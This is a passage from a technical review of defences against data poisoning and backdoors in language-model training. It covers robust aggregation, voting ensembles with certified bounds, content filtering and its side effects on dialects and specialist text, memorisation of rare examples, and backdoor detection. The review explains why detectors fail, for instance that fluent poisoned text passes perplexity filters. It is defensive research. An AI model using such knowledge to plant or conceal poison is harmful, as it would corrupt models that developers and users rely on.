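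Four defences gave similar results on AG News, which has four topics. Qwen's accuracy ranged from 85.7% with Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, to 89.0% with the team's own method, in which a small neural network learns which updates fit the group. On Yahoo! Answers, which has ten topics, the same two defences gave 54.1% and 61.1%. All of these figures come from training under attack, so they don't measure how much the defences would reduce accuracy if every contributor were honest.

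The weights that each defence gave to participants are more informative. FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of participants whose updates keep pointing the same way, excluded both attackers on AG News, but it also gave almost no weight to one of the five honest participants for most of the training. It still had the second-highest accuracy of the four defences with Qwen, at 88.0%, so overall accuracy gave little indication that an honest participant had been shut out.

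Such losses can be easier to see in individual subjects. Li and colleagues' method had the best overall scores, but Qwen predicted text about politics and government clearly better when trained with another defence. They suggest that reducing a distrusted participant's weight also loses any useful text that participant had on a particular topic.

How much an attack lowers accuracy also depends on the task. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports results for RoBERTa-large, another language model of BERT's generation, fine-tuned with a trimmed mean. The worst attacks lowered accuracy by about 1% in judging whether reviews were positive, but by 7% to 8% in sorting questions by type and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

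### Pretraining

No published work appears to have tested a robust aggregation rule against deliberate attackers in the pretraining of a large language model. Part of the reason is the memory these rules can require. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a batch without keeping the individual ones, whereas a median or trimmed mean needs all of them at once. With 1,000 contributors and a model with 7 billion parameters, storing one gradient per contributor at two bytes per number would take 14 terabytes.

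Simple caps have been easier to scale up. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on computers that anyone could volunteer over the internet. They rescaled every update to the same length before averaging, so nobody could dominate by sending a huge one. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of bad participants and did not slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated, but give no figures for either claim. They avoided more elaborate robust rules because many add heavy computation or slow training.

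The same group then trained a much larger, 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they scaled each update relative to the median length and checked whether a participant's update lowered the loss on small samples of text. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the group's model scored 80.6% and Meta's scored 84.3%.

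A model can therefore reach reasonable accuracy at this scale even when each participant's update is capped. But the participants all trained on portions of the same prepared web corpus, so their honest updates differed much less than updates from separate data sources would. These scores also don't measure how well the cap works under attack. And the cap can't remove poison already in the corpus, because an honest participant who trains on a planted page sends an update that includes the page's effect.

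*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with deliberately malicious participants, but without a robust average. Different computers hold different layers and pass intermediate results to one another, so there are no complete gradients to compare. Instead, trusted machines between the layers check each result against a running average and expel participants who deviate repeatedly. Across more than 75 attack setups, the attacks this method missed tended to do the least damage. However, the method detects sabotaged computation, and correct computation on poisoned text would not produce that kind of anomaly.

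### Training many models and taking a vote

Partition ensembles cap influence without inspecting gradients. The trainer divides the data into slices, trains one model on each, and uses the answer that most of the models give. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its slice, as long as adding the example doesn't move others between slices.

Levine and Feizi published a guarantee for this method in 2020, which Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, restate and extend. Suppose V₁ models vote for the leading answer and V₂ for the runner-up. Changing one example can at worst turn one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive any k changes if

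V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 500 models vote 400 to 100, the answer stays the same after any 149 changes to the training data. This guarantee holds however clever the attacker is and whether or not the original data was clean. But the number of changes tolerated is always less than half the number of models, and using more models leaves less data to train each one.

Text is harder to protect than a single answer, because one changed word can alter everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between chatbot replies into 20 slices and trained a copy of OLMo-1B on each. With the original vote, the first token was guaranteed to stay the same for 94.6% of prompts if an attacker changed one example, and for 45.5% if the attacker changed nine. A run-off vote, which other researchers introduced in 2023, raised these figures to 100% and 62.0%. Even with the run-off, the guarantee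 covered on average the first eight tokens when one example was changed and less than one token when nine were changed.

Many changes in wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker can't make a model produce a particular harmful text. For the same model as before, this guarantee held for about 21 tokens when the attacker changed one example and for nine tokens when the attacker changed nine examples.

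They also fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. For a typical request, an attacker would need to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the ensemble call the wrong tool. The ensemble chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training on 100 examples per copy was therefore enough to be useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy one model would have gained from training on all 50,000.

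Running the models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Ensembles resisted actual attacks much better than their guarantees required. When 10% of the preference data was poisoned to make OLMo-1B mention a chosen company or person, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the 20-model ensemble. The guarantee covers at most nine poisoned examples here, so it doesn't account for the difference. The ensemble may have done better because splitting the data gives each model only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, even though their share of its data stays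 the same. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for simple backdoors.

The guarantee is also pessimistic because it assumes that a single poisoned example can always flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. If each of 20 models could withstand ten, an attacker would need 110 wrong labels to flip ten votes. When the individual models were robust, a few large slices gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones, which eases the conflict between security and accuracy. The calculation applies only to wrong labels and very wide networks, so it doesn't yet cover planted web pages.

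The original guarantee would take a lot of compute to achieve in pretraining. To withstand the 250 planted documents used in Souly's experiments, a developer would need at least 501 models. Dividing Dolma 3 Mix among them would give each about 12 billion tokens, enough for a model with 600 million parameters by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Every answer would require running all 501 models. Ensembles that share a pretrained model, like those of Ghitu and Wicker, avoid most of this compute, but their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the shared model already contains a backdoor, every model in the ensemble may have it.

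## Filtering by content and what is lost with it

Developers can also remove unwanted text before training instead of limiting its influence during training. Content filters remove individual texts based on what they contain, rather than excluding whole sources that the developer doesn't trust. Filters remove some harmless text by mistake, and they can also reduce accuracy because text that is harmful in one way may be useful in another.

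### From labels to a threshold

Most developers build and run a filter in four steps.

1. People or a capable language model label a sample of documents as harmful or harmless.
2. The developer trains a small classifier on these labels to give any document a score between 0 and 1.
3. The developer chooses a threshold.
4. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and the developer removes every document that scores above the threshold.

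Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that really are harmful. If a share h of the corpus is harmful, and the filter has recall R and wrongly flags a share F of harmless documents, then

precision = hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

When harmful text is rare (small h), even a small F greatly lowers precision. The table shows this for an invented corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them harmful.

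| Threshold | Recall | Harmless documents flagged | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.02% | 400 | 200 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.5% | 100 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 90 harmful documents and 44,955 harmless ones, or about 500 harmless documents for each harmful one. At the same rates, a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix would lose 193 million harmless documents and still contain about 39,000 harmful ones. The problem doesn't show up on a balanced test set, where half the documents are harmful and the filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have a precision of 99.4%.

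Filters for rare faults therefore need very low false-alarm rates. These are achievable when the fault is easy to recognise, as repeated text is, but harmful meaning is much harder to recognise. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a large open model, gives figures for a detector of scanned pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. The detector catches 92.0% of these pages and wrongly flags 0.06% of clean ones, and 89.5% of the pages it flags are faulty. These figures imply that roughly one page in 200 is faulty. If the detector flagged 1% of clean pages instead, only about 34% of the pages it flagged would be faulty.

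A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). In the example, F1 is 0.67 at the highest threshold (0.9), 0.26 at the middle one and 0.04 at the lowest. Maximising F1 therefore means setting the threshold at 0.9, which leaves 400 harmful documents in the corpus. That may be acceptable if the documents contain insults, but not if they contain instructions for making weapons.

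A filter with imperfect recall also gives limited protection against deliberate poisoning. If an attack needs 250 documents, as in Souly's experiments, a filter with 90% recall only forces the attacker to plant about 2,500. Recall will be lower if the attacker writes text that looks ordinary.

### Removing medicine but keeping biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much filtering out one subject reduces a model's ability in neighbouring subjects. They tried to train models without medical knowledge but with knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages.

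Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter content, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. An article on hydroponic farming might mention *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens. In one version, the model saw medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them.

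To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They selected 600 features that another model had described as medical. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to "insert the catheter". The researchers then trained a classifier with 224 million parameters on 8.2 million labelled tokens, because running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

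An experiment with models of 521 million parameters varied the threshold of a filter for medical content so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened prediction of medical text equally, token filtering worsened prediction of biology text less. Stricter thresholds also worsened prediction of non-medical text, so the developer still had to balance removing medical knowledge against keeping the model accurate on other subjects.

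Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering on medicine as a compute slowdown, which is how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with the stricter kind of token filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

If developers increase data in proportion to model size, the computation needed for training grows with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the filtered models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models with roughly 330 million and 20 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study.

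Loss may also exaggerate the effect, because token filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words. The researchers therefore also gave the largest models exams, and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical questions. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 to 20. As a side effect, it slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but it had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

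When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold compensated for a poor classifier, but only in models large enough to learn the other subjects from the remaining text. The researchers also warn that very capable models might learn from the few dangerous passages the filter misses, in which case the benefit of filtering could start to shrink with scale.

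### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out training documents containing biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including a final stage of 50 billion with a higher proportion of instructions and specialist text. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about subjects related to biological weapons but not themselves hazardous.

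The filter used a list of keywords that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant documents, and it flagged any document containing two or more of them. The stronger version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the final-stage data. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and cleared almost half of them, so the filter removed only 4.96% of the final-stage documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

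The team also had to filter the test questions, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test. They discarded the questions that models could answer without reading them. On a version that scored each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern in medicine. A 1.8-billion-parameter model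 trained with their stricter token filter needed 13 times as many tokens to gain medical knowledge as a model of the same size that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning".

O'Brien and colleagues found no overall decline on general benchmarks outside biology. They used the non-biology parts of MMLU, two tests of everyday reasoning (PIQA and HellaSwag) and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The filter's many false alarms therefore did little measurable harm. But the team repeated some text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. A developer with little text to spare might see performance fall more, and the team acknowledges that removing so much data could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

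The filtered models could still answer questions when the team gave them a passage containing the answer, so a search tool can supply what training left out. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The team also notes that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much in absolute terms. Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 US dollars to make.

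Filtering out a subject leaves a model with few facts that could contradict a false claim, which might make poisoning easier. In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers mixed deliberately false biology papers into the final training stage, hoping to make the dangerous knowledge harder to restore. The false papers brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and they often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough biological vocabulary to guess better, but did not form a coherent set of false beliefs. Gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore not always easy to fill with falsehoods, at least when each false document contains different invented claims.

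### When removing toxic text backfires

Filtering out insults, hate speech and other toxic text has had more mixed results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), an early large comparison, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a cleaned set of web pages. Removing toxic pages made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on unrelated subjects. Removing low-quality pages made them better at answering questions.

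| Filter | Share of text kept | Average change in question-answering scores |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7% |
| Quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the toxicity filter may have lowered scores just because it left less text. But the quality filter raised scores even when it removed more than half the text, so the amount of text can't be the only factor. Toxic pages in C4 were also longer and better written on average than other pages. In another corpus, books scored high on both toxicity and quality, since novels contain swearing and sex but are also well edited.

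A model's ability to recognise toxicity matters because developers later train it to avoid toxic answers. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues made toxicity easier to suppress by adding posts from the forum 4chan to C4 while keeping the amount of C4 text constant. Before any attempt to suppress toxicity, the model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored 49.5 on a 100-point toxicity scale, against 41.4 for the one trained without them. Mild steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, reduced the first score to 16.3 but the second only to 36.3. Preference training also worked better on the model trained with 4chan posts, though ordinary fine-tuning on example answers made little difference.

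The evidence that such models also resist attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks on the 4chan model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the other model. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more, which may have left it less able to give usable harmful answers.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that filtering out harmful pages can leave a model less safe after later fine-tuning. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters only on pages that scored 0. After safety training, this model and an unfiltered one both refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned both on school mathematics, which is harmless material but tends to weaken safety training. After this, harmful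 requests succeeded 43.8% of the time with the filtered model and 38.8% with the unfiltered one.

Replacing harmful text worked better than removing it. The researchers had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages as educational ones and turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

| Pretraining text | Success of harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics |
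|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages with a special tag, which the model could avoid when writing, lowered the rate further to about 8%. Models trained with these measures did about as well on general benchmarks as those trained on raw web text. So a developer can reduce harmful behaviour without losing much accuracy, but must rewrite a lot of text. The team's rewritten pages alone came to over 100 billion tokens.

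### Removing knowledge and removing examples of bad conduct

O'Brien and colleagues propose that these results differ because some filters target knowledge and others target conduct. Precise facts, such as how to modify a particular virus, appear in few documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do both from ordinary language. Removing the worst examples therefore leaves the ability in place and takes away material the model could use to learn what to avoid.

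This is still a hypothesis, since no experiment has applied the same filter to both kinds of target in the same models. It fits the results of another test, in which O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* with harmful fine-tuning. The filtered versions did not consistently resist it better than the unfiltered ones.

Rathi and Radford trained their medicine-free models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with the stricter token filter refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. As a related explanation, they suggest that such a model only has to detect words it never learned. A model that avoids toxicity must determine from context whether familiar words are toxic, which is harder without examples.

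A follow-up test supports this account. The filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse only some of them.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers filtered, so removing knowledge doesn't automatically make a model easier to control. The model trained with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as medical ones, and the model trained with the milder token filter refused slightly fewer medical questions than the one trained with no filter.

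### Whose writing filters remove

A filter wrongly removes some writers' text more often than others'. Suppose that it removes 2% of most harmless text but 20% of harmless text in a dialect that makes up 0.5% of the corpus. The overall share of harmless text removed rises only from 2% to 2.09%, and a benchmark in standard English would show no difference, yet the dialect has lost a fifth of its harmless text. Such a filter also lowers heterogeneity by removing contributors who differ from the rest, which makes manipulation easier to resist but harms the contributors it removes.

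Toxicity classifiers are prone to this error because they can mistake a way of speaking for an insult. *How AI Fails*, a 2025 teaching tool, shows this with pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. The accompanying paper concludes that the classifier penalises people for how they say something. A model trained on text filtered this way may see less of the dialect and handle it worse.

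Quality filters have a similar bias. Many developers train them to favour pages that resemble a reference collection such as Wikipedia. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also describes how filtering removes minority dialects and less common languages. Language identification software often mislabels them, and filters that keep only predictable text discard text that differs from the examples the developer used to define "predictable".

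The survey relies on studies from 2020 to 2024, and developers have changed their filters since then. Newer filters may be better or worse for these writers, and overall benchmark scores don't show which.

Filters can also remove specialist text. Longpre and colleagues found that medical papers, academic writing and code scored low on a quality classifier, although a filter based on that classifier improved answers to biomedical and academic questions more than most others. Reflection calculated that widely used rules for cleaning web text would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, science and code pages that it eventually kept, which contain about 1.8 trillion tokens. The company avoided this loss by sorting pages by subject and then writing separate rules for each subject.

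Quality classifiers also differ in which pages they rate highly. Reflection tested two popular open classifiers on a small set of pages chosen to expose mistakes, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The test measured how often a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two scored 0.65 and 0.52, while Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. The comparison favours Reflection because it decided which pages were good, but it shows how much a corpus can depend on one developer's judgement.

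### What one developer filters

O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. Reflection's report on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, gives unusual detail about quality but much less about safety.

Before filtering, Reflection had 111 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, simple rules reduced that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion. How much a developer should discard depends on the size of the model. In Reflection's tests, the smallest models did best when trained on the top three of 20 quality levels, while the largest did best with the top six. The company kept the top nine for Beam, expecting the trend to continue. If it does, a strict filter that improves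 a small model could make a large one worse.

For safety, Reflection says it removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data. It also removed duplicates so that the model would memorise less, but with deduplication, whether one document is kept depends on the others, which complicates privacy guarantees. The report gives no token counts for these safety filters. It mentions no filter for weapons-related knowledge, and says future filtering will include detection aimed at individual harms.

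Beam can therefore answer many questions about dangerous biology. It scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Reflection relies on later training to make Beam refuse harmful requests, and reports that it refuses or redirects 88.9% of them. But anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and O'Brien's results suggest that fine-tuning would undo this training much faster than it would teach a model knowledge it had never learned. Reflection judges the added risk to be limited because comparable open models have similar abilities. By the same reasoning, filtering by one developer would give the public little protection while other open models have the same knowledge.

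## Telling manipulated data from rare honest data

Developers can filter out text they have already decided to exclude, but they usually don't know what an attacker has planted, so most methods for detecting deliberate manipulation look for unusual examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, gives the reasoning: poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so they should stand out.

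A filter that removes unusual text to keep out poisoned data also removes honest text about rare subjects or from small groups of writers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that people write so differently that style alone often reveals who wrote a message. When honest writers differ more from each other, a filter must accept a wider range of text as normal, which leaves more room for poisoned text.

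### Why an accurate model memorises rare examples

The cost of removing unusual examples depends on how much a model learns from examples that appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it can learn a great deal from them, because real data has a long tail in which a few subjects are common and very many are rare. Feldman counts an example as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise. For example i in a dataset S,

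memorisation of i = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i)

A small version of one of Feldman's cases shows why this matters. Suppose a model must answer yes-or-no questions, and knowing about one subject doesn't help with any other. Half of all questions concern 500 uncommon subjects, each coming up once in 1,000 questions. The other half concern 500,000 very rare subjects, each coming up once in a million. The developer trains the model on 1,000 random questions with their answers.

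1. On average, 184 of the uncommon subjects appear exactly once in the training set (500 × 0.999^999). So do about 500 of the very rare ones.
2. A model that memorises these 684 answers will get later questions on the same subjects right. A model that ignores them has to guess, and is right half the time.
3. Memorising the 184 answers on uncommon subjects raises accuracy by 9.2 percentage points (184 × 0.1% × ½). The other 500 answers add only 0.025 points.
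4. The developer could delete those 500 almost without loss, but has no way to find them. Each of the 684 is a single question on a subject that appears nowhere else in the data.

Suppose manipulators have planted wrong answers to a tenth of the 684 questions. A model that memorises all the answers is still right nine times in ten on these rare subjects, compared with five in ten for guessing, and gains 7.4 points. Memorising beats guessing until half the answers are false, so the most accurate model memorises the planted answers along with the honest ones. On a common subject, the model can instead infer the right answer from other examples and ignore the false one.

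Feldman's theorem covers the general case. With correct labels, a learning method's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the trained model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subject, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a random subject and n is the number of training examples,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

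In the small case, τ₁ is about 0.27/n. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subjects, where the frequency of the i-th most common subject is proportional to 1/i (Zipf's law). In that case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and 17% of the examples are the only ones on their subject. A model that guesses among ten classes on those examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a task where even the best method is wrong about 15% of the time.

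The loss is negligible if no subject has a frequency near 1/n, because single examples then come only from subjects too rare to matter. The theorem also matters less when a model can work out an answer from related examples, as a language model often can. Still, experiments in image recognition support it. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that models memorise a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers, and correct but atypical images, and that removing these examples significantly lowers accuracy.

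The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising individual examples, but leaves open whether such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

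Language models do memorise training text. In the usual test, a researcher gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues word for word. Even large commercial models can reproduce training text almost exactly, according to *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures memorisation in bits, and its predictions of the total for training sequences of different lengths were off by 1.7% on average. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports that memorisation affects factual questions most and that this effect grows with model size. Factual questions about rare subjects are the closest match to Feldman's model. But none of these measurements shows how much accuracy a language model would lose if it stopped memorising rare text.

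### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

A backdoor takes more than one example to plant, so it should leave a pattern in the data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell such a pattern from the ones a model is supposed to learn. They added hats to some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify images containing hats as cats. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and correctly labelled, so a detector that flagged it would also have to flag other rare but honest combinations.

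Some triggers work even on models trained without poisoned data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and they cite earlier work in which antlers caused models to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. Deleting every training image that contributes to such a shortcut would remove honest pictures of tennis balls and deer.

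These are demonstrations, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result. A detector must decide whether an attacker has replaced part of a training set, given the exact distribution of clean data but not the attacker's distribution. If the number of possible examples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than random guessing. Collecting more clean samples can't help, because the detector already has the exact distribution they come from.

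For example, suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of K possible texts, and poisoned ones come from a secretly chosen half of those texts. Both kinds look like random draws until texts begin to repeat, which takes roughly √K draws. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are K = 10³⁰ possible ten-word messages. A detector with an error rate of at most 10% would then need a training set of about 900 trillion messages, according to the formula that Pichler and colleagues prove.

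Real text is far from uniform, so this worst case is weak evidence about any particular corpus. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every attack and every kind of data, but not detectors designed for specific attacks or kinds of data.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Pichler and colleagues show that detection becomes possible when the attacker's distribution is known, or when poisoned examples never resemble clean ones. It is also possible when examples can take very few distinct values, as in a small table of categories. Practical defences rely on looser assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues list most of these assumptions and how they fail.

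| Assumption | How a defence uses it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the model | Remove outliers in the model's internal activity | The attacker designs poison to blend in |
| The trigger is small or simple | Search for small triggers | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | Keep examples that help to predict one another | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
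| Every useful feature appears in many honest examples | Train models on separate slices and take a vote | Accuracy depends on rare examples |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | Remove the examples that contain the strongest feature | An honest feature is stronger, or the backdoor no longer gains from extra examples |

The last assumption comes from Khaddaj and colleagues, who define a feature's strength as the effect of one more training example that contains it. If g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on k others that have it, the strength is g(k + 1) − g(k). An effective backdoor must be strong at some k, because the trigger controls the model's output only after training on enough poisoned examples.

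To estimate strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each of eight attacks, each model on a random part of CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% for one attack. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points from about 87%. Deleting a tenth of the images at random would have caused part of that loss. A rival method, based on the third assumption in the table, lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point, but it left accuracy at 71% on images with one of the triggers.

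The strongest-feature assumption at first failed in one of the eight experiments. Half of the poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding one more changed nothing. Training on smaller subsets fixed this, but the researchers noticed the problem only because they knew which images were poisoned. The procedure also involved training 100,000 models, which would be infeasible with foundation models.

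### Detection signals and their error rates

Defences for language models use signals that need less computation. The simplest is an outlier score such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a small language model predicts each text. The developer removes the texts with the highest scores. This filters out gibberish but not fluent poisoned text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a test on three fine-tuning datasets, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two, so flagging examples at random would have worked better. The poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text.

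A second signal is loss during training: the developer removes examples that the model still predicts badly after some training, because false labels should be hard to learn. But in the same three datasets, the poisoned examples had lower losses than almost all of the clean ones. Removing the examples with the lowest losses would have worked here, but a developer would have to know that in advance, and it could also remove ordinary text that the model has learned well.

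More elaborate outlier detectors did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). Most versions of three such detectors and a language-model judge caught no poisoned examples. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) offers an explanation, although it concerns documents that a model looks up rather than trains on. Surface statistics don't measure whether a passage is true, so they can't flag a fluent passage whose only defect is that it is false.

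Influence estimates are based on a training example's effect on the model, not its appearance. They approximate how the model's output would change if the developer removed that example (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025). Poisoned examples should score high because they have to teach the model an association that other examples don't support. For this reason, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) selects the most influential 20% of examples for a second check, which examines their meaning.

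*f-INE* (2025) tests such a shortlist on poisoned instructions that made a model write more negatively about Joe Biden. The top 20% of the data included just over 60% of the poisoned instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method and 20% by chance. Deleting that 20% would therefore leave almost 40% of the poison. The researchers measured influence on questions about Biden, so a developer would first need to suspect the right subject.

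A developer who doesn't know which examples to suspect can measure how much each example influences the model's answer to that same example. But honest rare examples also score high on this measure, which is Feldman's definition of memorisation. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, concludes that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable at training time.

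The best recent results come from comparing gradients. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) arrange each example's gradient as a matrix and measure how evenly it spreads over different directions. They expect a poisoned example's gradient to spread more evenly, because the example teaches both the normal task and the planted response. They compared their filter with CUBE, which clusters examples by the model's internal activity, and GraCeFul, which clusters them by gradient. The tests used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, and four attacks that each poisoned 10% of the data. The table's removal rates for clean examples in poisoned data are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

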